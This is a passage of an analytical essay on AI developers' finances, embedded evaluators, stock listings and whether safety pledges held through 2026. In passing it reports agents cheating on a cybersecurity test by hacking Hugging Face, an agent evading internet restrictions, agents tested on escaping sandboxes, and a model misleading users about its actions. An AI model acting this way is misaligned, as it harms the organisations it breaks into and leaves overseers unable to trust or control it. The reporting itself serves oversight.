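The companies kept other kinds of control. Until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project for any reason without METR telling the public. It could also have that information removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned this in the report only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that its need for good working relationships influenced its decision to allow silent exits and its choice of which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and an organisation that wanted to please the companies is unlikely to have published these admissions. Still, F was above zero for METR even though it charged no fees.

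Confidentiality makes it harder to tell when a company has quietly dropped out. METR explains in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that when it works on an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer it comes from, and they discuss it under a codename. Developers have good reasons to insist on this, but outsiders cannot notice that a company has left if they never knew it was taking part.

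### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Sam Altman soon made the same promise for OpenAI. Until recently, most outside evaluators had tested a model only shortly before its public release. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing shortly before release could not have prevented the incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

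Embedded evaluators can see more than outside ones, but the developer can withdraw that extra access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings.

On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls and a board committee. It also encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). This clause does not define independence or give anyone other than the company the choice of auditor, so it could also describe a Gujarat factory's arrangement with its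 auditor under the old rules. According to CNBC, it was still unclear weeks later who would fund evaluators, how much access they would get and to whom they would report.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, while the non-profits with which it was discussing trials would use their own money. Accenture is large enough to survive losing an evaluation fee, but if it upset Anthropic it could also lose the joint business group that the two companies have run under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture does not appear to meet the standard set out in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses.

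Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, sets out its own standard, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic announced at the same time that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It was also working with another outside evaluator, SecureBio. Publication matters because an evaluator who reports only to the company cannot help anyone else enforce the company's promises.

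OpenAI took longer, and a dispute over its staff came first. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC, two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear could hinder evaluators, who need to talk to employees to learn which records to ask for.

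On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

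Apollo has less freedom with what it learns from OpenAI's staff. It can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers that it refused, which is an improvement on the silence METR had to accept in its pilot.

Under the other agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI made voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord,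 whose terms are less demanding than that promise.

None of these published terms gives an evaluator a lasting right of access. OpenAI can replace Apollo without expelling it, by waiting four months and choosing someone else. Apollo therefore has an incentive to avoid annoying OpenAI, whoever pays its staff. Paying Apollo from a central pool like Gujarat's would not remove that incentive, because only OpenAI can grant the access. OpenAI could weaken that incentive by promising access for several years, like a donor signing an irrevocable grant, and agreeing to announce publicly if it ended the arrangement early.

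## How financially independent are AI developers, and of whom?

OpenAI can choose which evaluators see its unreleased models, but it depends on other companies' chips and outside funding to train them. Most AI developers are in the same position. Computing power is so expensive that some have agreed to spend many times more on it than they have ever earned.

### Anthropic's income and its bills

Anthropic's finances are the easiest to examine, because it had to publish a prospectus before listing its shares in November 2026. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter. The 2025 figure comes from audited annual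 accounts, but the 2026 figures are the company's own, since auditors don't normally audit results for part of a year.

Multiplying Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by four gives a run rate of about $68 billion, which is what its revenue would be over a year if business stayed as it is. Anthropic has never had that much revenue in a year.

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but this figure is of little use in judging its independence. About $94.3 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could convert into shares had risen in value. Anthropic's operating result, which excludes such charges, was a profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to compute that Anthropic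 bought at short notice.

Anthropic was roughly breaking even and had spent little of its investors' money. Its difficulty is what it has agreed to pay later. By 10 November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is more than twenty times all the revenue Anthropic had earned since 2023. The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is slightly more than its run rate, and doesn't include salaries. About half of the total is due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That works out at almost $120 billion a year after that first year.

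Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The listing raised about $79 billion more, and a private sale of shares to business partners another $26 billion. The total, around $237 billion before fees, would cover the next year's commitments three times over, but only about a quarter of all its commitments. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the payments due from late 2027 would exceed revenue by almost $50 billion a year. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, raise more money or renegotiate its commitments.

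Commitments like these also make restraint more expensive. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier, smaller total of $518 billion, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the compute. If holding back a model for safety reasons cost Anthropic a fifth of a year's revenue, or nearly $14 billion, it would still owe most of its committed compute payments, so L would be close to the full $14 billion. A company that rented its compute by the day could offset some of the lost revenue by renting less.

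It could afford that, since $14 billion is about 6 per cent of its cash. Anthropic can survive a good deal of pressure in the short run, but it could not hold back its products for a decade.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Less is known about OpenAI, which has not published audited accounts. CNBC, citing unnamed sources, reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025 and spent $8 billion more cash than it brought in. OpenAI has grown since then, but in August Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that its losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue.

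OpenAI's spending plans are on a similar scale to Anthropic's. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By the following February, according to CNBC, it was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. An earlier report in The Information put its projected cash burn at $115 billion through 2029. These plans and forecasts have changed often, but under any of them OpenAI needs investors for years. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company was seeking another $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, and that the Japanese group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were in talks to take part.

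The terms of such deals can matter as much as their size, because an investor who still holds back most of the money has more influence than one who has already paid. When Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, it committed $15 billion at once and made the rest conditional.

Google DeepMind does not depend on outside investors, because its parent company, Alphabet, pays for its work. Alphabet's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of just over $400 billion and about $73 billion in cash left over after it had invested $91 billion, mainly in data centres and computers. But the laboratory gets practically all its money from Alphabet, which could overrule it. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google DeepMind negotiated for years for a legal structure that would make it more independent of Google, but the talks ended without one in 2021.

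Meta pays for its AI models mostly from advertising, which brought in nearly all of its $201 billion of audited revenue in 2025. It has millions of advertisers, and when more than a thousand of them boycotted Facebook in July 2020 over its handling of hate speech, the company's revenue for that quarter was still 22 per cent higher than a year earlier. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so other shareholders cannot remove him. An outsider would find it equally hard to make Meta keep a promise or break one. But Meta wants more capital than its advertising provides. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reported that Meta aimed to raise up to $95 billion in its largest ever sale of shares.

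### What each party can withhold

Safe Superintelligence, a small laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, depends on fewer parties because it was set up to do research without selling products along the way. The table compares it with the larger developers.

| Party | What it can withhold | Most exposed | Least exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | New capital and, if they have enough votes, the directors' jobs | OpenAI, which spends more than it earns, and Safe Superintelligence, which began without income | Google DeepMind, as long as Alphabet pays |
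| Cloud and chip suppliers | Compute, especially capacity not yet under contract | Anthropic, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence | Google DeepMind, whose parent designs chips and runs data centres |
| Governments as customers | Contracts | None depends heavily on them for income | Safe Superintelligence |
| Governments as licensors | Export licences, building permits and approval of mergers | OpenAI, whose planned data centres in the Gulf need American chips | Safe Superintelligence, which has little to build |
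| Business customers | Fees, often at short notice | Anthropic | Safe Superintelligence |
| Employees with shares | Their work and their knowledge | Safe Superintelligence, where a few people matter most | Meta, which can outbid most rivals for replacements |

The same company can appear in several rows. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. Both also sell it compute and have their own AI models. The partners that bought $26 billion of its shares were AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Much of that money will go back to suppliers like them to pay for chips and data centres. If backers with such similar interests count as one group, Anthropic has fewer separate sources of money than it has investors.

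These companies have little say in Anthropic's formal decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its Class N shares, held mainly by strategic partners, carry no votes except where the law requires them. The companies' influence comes from the compute they supply. Long contracts reduce that influence, and a supplier with a $100 billion stake would also damage its own investment by refusing to deliver. But Anthropic expects to need more capacity than it has ordered, and it must compete for that capacity with buyers that have "significantly greater financial resources than us", according to the prospectus as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Some of those buyers are its suppliers. Switching suppliers would not remove every dependence, since TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan.

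No customer provided more than 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although the five largest together provided about 25 per cent. *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (New Republic, 2026) attributes about a fifth of revenue to two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. The figures are compatible if each of the two provided just under 10 per cent. If those identifications are right, two of the biggest customers are also major suppliers of compute, and SpaceX is a rival developer as well. They may therefore threaten Anthropic's independence more than their share of revenue suggests.

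Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that most customers pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. While that lasts, it can replace a customer who leaves in protest, much as Kilgore expected to replace General Motors.

Some customers give Anthropic a reason to relax its own rules, even if they never threaten it. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI companies training models on Claude's answers. At the third-quarter rate, that would be $3 billion to $5 billion a year, which is part of G, the gain from not enforcing those terms.

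Governments influence AI developers more through their legal powers than as customers. A Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million is less than half of 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue. OpenAI could not comfortably complete its change of legal structure in 2025 until the attorneys general of California and Delaware had agreed not to oppose it. A developer's accounts do not show how much it would lose if a government refused it a permit.

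Employees can make a developer more or less likely to keep its commitments. Much of their wealth is in shares, so a promise that lowers the share price costs them money. But they can also leave, as nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to do when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Weber thought that people with private means could afford to act on their convictions, and an engineer who has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign over a broken promise. She can also afford to retire, and the company would then lose someone who might have objected.

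### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator on 1 June 2026 and made a version public on 26 October. Its shares, priced at $83, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and opened at $111.50, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

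OpenAI has moved more slowly. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would list in 2027 or sooner. Altman then ruled out a listing in 2026, and on 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, said he expected OpenAI to be ready in 2027.

Selling shares provides permanent capital. A bank can demand repayment of a loan, but a shareholder who is unhappy with Anthropic can only sell the shares to somebody else, and the company keeps the money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei as promising on the day of the listing that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and saying that its stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". The extra cash certainly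 raises R, the loss that Anthropic can survive, but it is harder to establish whether it strengthens anyone's resolve.

A listing also lets outsiders see how financially independent a company is. Before November, estimates of Anthropic's compute commitments ranged from $518 billion to more than $800 billion, partly because they counted different things. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) found that the table of contractual obligations had been blank in the first confidential filing, in five confidential amendments and in the public version of 26 October. Anthropic filled it in on 2 November, giving a total of $895.4 billion. It also disclosed a further $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under arrangements without fixed amounts. These numbers are useful to investors and to anyone trying to judge what a pause would cost.

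But the company also acquires shareholders who bought in the hope of a higher price. An investor with 5 per cent of BP's shares could add to the pressure for a change of strategy, but the same stake would achieve less at Anthropic. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects four of its seven directors. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objected that this gives public shareholders no voice, so they must trust the founders to do the right thing for humanity. Someone worried about pressure from investors might welcome that, but it also removes one group that could hold the founders to account.

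Shareholders who can't vote out the directors can still sell their shares, and a falling price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay staff in shares. The price can move quickly. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some financial details at an investor event. Most existing shareholders cannot sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, and the founders are restricted for up to a year, so the full effect on employees and founders will not be clear until well into 2027.

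The founders' financial interest in the share price may shrink. They can each sell or give away 98 per cent of the shares they held at the listing before losing their say over the controlling share, and they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80 per cent eventually. Founders who did so would gain less from breaking a promise to please investors, but would also lose less if breaking it damaged the company.

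### What the developers say about their own money

Anthropic's fullest statement about money and its mission is in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour it wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic says that commercial success lets it study the most advanced models and influence policy and industry norms. It also acknowledges that this success brings competitive pressure, and says of the success that it must be "willing to let it go whenever doing so serves our mission".

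Sceptics can counter with the prospectus, in which Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its compute commitments. A company can believe both this statement and the earlier one, but each new compute commitment makes the earlier one more expensive to act on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic also claimed that holding back alone would not slow the whole field's progress.

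According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), the prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This is some evidence on the other side, but a delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up commercial success. Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the passage in the constitution, which is closer to Singer's expression of resolve than to a promise.

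Amodei was more frank about the pressure to raise money in a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired obtained. He said Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought there was $100 billion or more of capital in the Middle East, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it.

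He wanted the investors to have a purely financial role, and he opposed building the most important data centres in the region. But he recognised that the hope of further investment could give them "soft power" and make later demands harder to resist. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such demands, and refusing them if they came. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX helped lead a larger round in February 2026.

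Critics could reasonably call this hypocritical, since Amodei had often argued that democracies should keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states. The memo is more relevant to independence as a first-hand account of resource dependence. Anthropic had dropped one limit on whose money it would take because it needed the money, and Amodei foresaw that the next limit might come under the same pressure. The listing has since made any single fund easier to replace. Together with the private placement, it raised about as much at once as Amodei had hoped to find in the whole region.

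Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid these problems by having no customers. Its founders said in 2024 that under its business model "safety, security, and progress are all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It planned to build a safe superintelligence and no other product before it. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, and a funding round had valued it at $32 billion, according to press reports that relied largely on unnamed sources. Its backers reportedly included Alphabet and Nvidia, and Google's cloud business supplied it with chips.

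Three billion dollars may not buy enough time. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, so the same money would have lasted it about two months. Sutskever has argued that such comparisons exaggerate the gap, because large developers use much of their compute to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's bill went on training, research and internal use. At that rate, $3 billion would still have lasted only about three months. A laboratory that looks for new ideas and trains smaller models can make the money last much longer, but it will have to go back to investors or to a supplier if an idea works and needs a very large training run.

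The company's funding did not prevent it from losing people, either. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company, and after Sutskever refused, his co-founder and chief executive Daniel Gross left to join Meta. Later that year Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan to release nothing until the end might change, partly because he now saw value in letting people experience powerful AI earlier. He gave a reason of principle, not a financial one. The company had no customers and few public commitments, so nobody was in a position to penalise it for changing the plan.

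## Did money decide which AI safety promises held?

Safe Superintelligence made few public commitments. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have made many more, and several became expensive to keep. Some failed when the developer was short of money, and others when it had more than ever.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and did not want Google alone to control it. In 2019, *1843* magazine reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. According to 9to5Google's summary of the report, an ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Outsiders never learned for certain who sat on the board.

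The founders later wanted stronger protection than a contract with their parent company, and in the talks that ended in 2021 they sought a structure similar to a non-profit's. DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed the group. DeepMind announced its first profit, of £44 million, for 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so Alphabet in effect decided whether it made a profit.

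Ownership explains this at least as well as resource dependence does. A subsidiary needs its parent's consent to leave even if it has plenty of outside customers. Ben & Jerry's earned its own money, but Unilever could still sell part of the Ben & Jerry's business. More money would have helped DeepMind's founders most before the sale to Google, when they could still have refused to sell. They accepted partly because Google could supply cash and computing power.

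DeepMind has not announced an AGI, so nobody has had to honour the agreement. After a reorganisation in 2026, several engineers told Fortune (2026) they worried that losing Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who had led DeepMind, meant the "firewall" between the laboratory and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

Google also dropped a promise it could easily afford to keep. In 2018 it pledged not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025, though Alphabet had plenty of cash and did not need military contracts to survive. Hassabis and a colleague defended the change in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI.

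### OpenAI's non-profit and its investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no investors to satisfy. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but it received only about $130 million in donations, and training larger models would cost billions. In March 2019 it created a company, under the non-profit's control, that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

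OpenAI said it created a for-profit arm because it needed capital and a way to attract staff, and its accounts support this. Google could offer researchers shares, which a non-profit could not. OpenAI had also lost an important donor when Elon Musk left its board in 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months after the change. A large endowment might have delayed the change for some years, but OpenAI would eventually have faced the same choice if it had wanted to train the largest models.

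The new structure depended on the non-profit's board being able to overrule people with money at stake. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The outside directors who voted to dismiss him held no shares in OpenAI, so they had no financial reason to please its investors. But the company depended heavily on Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion and supplied its computing power. Altman's departure also put at risk a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, in which employees were about to sell some of their shares.

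Three days later Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and soon said it would match their pay. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board agreed to take Altman back within five days of dismissing him, and most of its members left. The board had the legal power to keep him out, but using it might have left almost no company to govern. Cox's kings were similarly safe because Parliament could not easily use a punishment that would also hurt everyone else.

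The crisis is weaker evidence about safety promises than people often assume. The board did not accuse Altman of breaking a specific promise, and it explained his dismissal poorly to employees, many of whom trusted him. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. Outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion because the review did not produce a written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation.

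By late 2024 OpenAI wanted to end the non-profit's control, arguing that it needed a more conventional structure to raise enough money. Its investors' terms made this more urgent. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. The terms of a $40 billion round in March 2025 let SoftBank halve the total if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of that year.

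OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. The restructuring it completed that October removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. After the restructuring, the foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

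OpenAI needed its investors' money throughout, so its finances alone do not explain why it kept one part of the promise and dropped the other. The law is a better explanation. The attorneys general could have sued to stop the non-profit from giving up control, and OpenAI kept the part they cared about most. The non-profit's control may be weaker in practice than on paper, since nearly the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect. Tech Brew reports that Altman's allies fill the board, and that insiders say OpenAI's founding charter no longer guides the company.

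### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It gave the job to a new "Superalignment" team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, a safety researcher. Less than a year later both resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, folding its work into other research, as Goldman (2024) reported. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

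Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got the promised computing power, citing unnamed people familiar with its work. Quartz, drawing on the same reporting, wrote that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The *New Yorker* later put the team's share of OpenAI's computing power at only 1 or 2 per cent, mostly on the company's oldest hardware.

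Some of this may be a dispute about what the promise meant. It covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total had since tripled, the promised amount would have been about 7 per cent of the new total. OpenAI might also have planned to provide most of it towards the end of the four years. But neither possibility explains why OpenAI dissolved the team with three years to go, and 7 per cent would still have been several times what the team reportedly received.

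OpenAI was well funded in 2023. Microsoft had agreed in January to a new investment, which the press reported as $10 billion, and ChatGPT was bringing in more than $1 billion a year by the autumn. But OpenAI was short of chips, which were hard to buy at any price. Any chip the Superalignment team used could not be used to serve customers or train the next product, so G was high. P was low because no outsider could measure how much computing power the team received, and no contract entitled the team to any.

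The researchers hurt OpenAI by leaving, and Leike soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI had probably underestimated the harm, but it had already broken the promise by the time they left. More cash would have helped only if OpenAI could have bought chips with it quickly, and even then its product teams would have wanted those chips.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its responsible scaling policy in September 2023. The policy required a set of safeguards for each level of model capability and committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

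The policy did place some burdens on Anthropic. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it applied stricter safeguards. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against the most sophisticated insiders. Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it, as Singer's argument about promises to oneself would predict.

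Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic 2026). The old version had what Semafor calls a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would stop training at a set threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Version 3.0 removed that trigger and relied more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. A board member wrote that Anthropic should respond more flexibly instead of "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which Elster had made the standard example of self-binding.

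Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited competition as the reason. He told *Time*, as quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

A lack of money cannot explain the change. Anthropic had raised $30 billion that month, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about seven times its revenue for all of 2025. The Pentagon was pressing the company at the time, but over military use of Claude, not the pledge to pause.

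Competition fits better, and the condition helps to explain why money did not protect against it. A rival that keeps training makes it more attractive for Anthropic to break its promise to pause, which raises G. This can happen even to a company that sincerely wants to reduce danger, because a pause prevents less harm if somebody else builds the same model a few months later. New sources of income do not solve this problem because they reduce L, and the rival is not withdrawing funds from Anthropic as a punishment for pausing.

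Each month of restraint also costs a company more as it grows. If a pause cost Anthropic a tenth of a year's revenue, it would have lost about $460 million at its 2025 level and nearly $7 billion at the rate it reached in the third quarter of 2026.

The competition argument comes from Anthropic itself and flatters the company by presenting the change as good for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suspects that little changed except Anthropic's honesty, and approves of another commentator's view that it had "stopped pretending to have red lines" at which it would pause alone. A defence of the policy on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lends this some support, as it says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. If so, the original promise may have been weak enough from the start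 to break without pressure from money or competition.

The research organisation GovAI takes a milder view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a developer will not keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. By 26 May 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3. Outsiders relying on such a policy have to check which version is in force.

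### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI and Anthropic began holding back some of their work. Their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and their newest models were becoming much better at finding security flaws.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to a responsible scaling policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI slowed work on Astra, as the framework required. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.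 Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

This is the best example of a developer keeping an earlier promise. OpenAI had written down the threshold in advance and acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed it. It slowed down even though an April 2025 revision to the framework let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

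OpenAI did not slow down for long, and restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was at the Critical level. Two days later, the company began releasing it to selected customers, with restrictions on its most dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed the framework by holding back for a few weeks to add safeguards, but we cannot tell from this episode whether it would have waited six months.

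Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks that summer. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of its agents found a gap in its internet restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its test environments and fixed the flaws they found.

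OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and sometimes continued risky tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that every safety decision involved a trade-off and that this model had fallen short.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

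| What the developer held back | How long | Earlier promise cited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: work on Astra and some training, August | Two weeks for most of the affected training, somewhat longer for the largest run | Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic: some training of unreleased models, summer | Several weeks | None |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models, September | 11 days | None |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely, but OpenAI hopes to reuse the underlying model | None |
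| Anthropic: training of its next model, November | At least six weeks | None |

Most of these are cases of voluntary restraint, not promise-keeping. They are evidence that a developer can afford to hold back, but we can't tell from them whether a promise made it do so.

The costs are hard to measure from outside. Six weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be almost $8 billion, but the company kept selling its existing models, so it lost only the revenue its next model would have added. OpenAI likewise still had GPT-6 Astra to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1. Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Six weeks is also a substantial delay when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

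Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after it announced the delay. That added more than $80 billion to the company's value. Part of the rise may have been due to unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption. The shares had also fallen a long way since their first day of trading. One morning's trading is weak evidence that shareholders will tolerate restraint, but it shows that a pause need not cause a sell-off.

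The timing fits Amodei's claim that a stronger balance sheet would strengthen the company's resolve. But Anthropic had other reasons to act. Earlier that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Several well-known safety researchers had recently broken with the company. A company that recruits people partly through its reputation for safety has reason to fear such criticism, so P may have risen as well as R.

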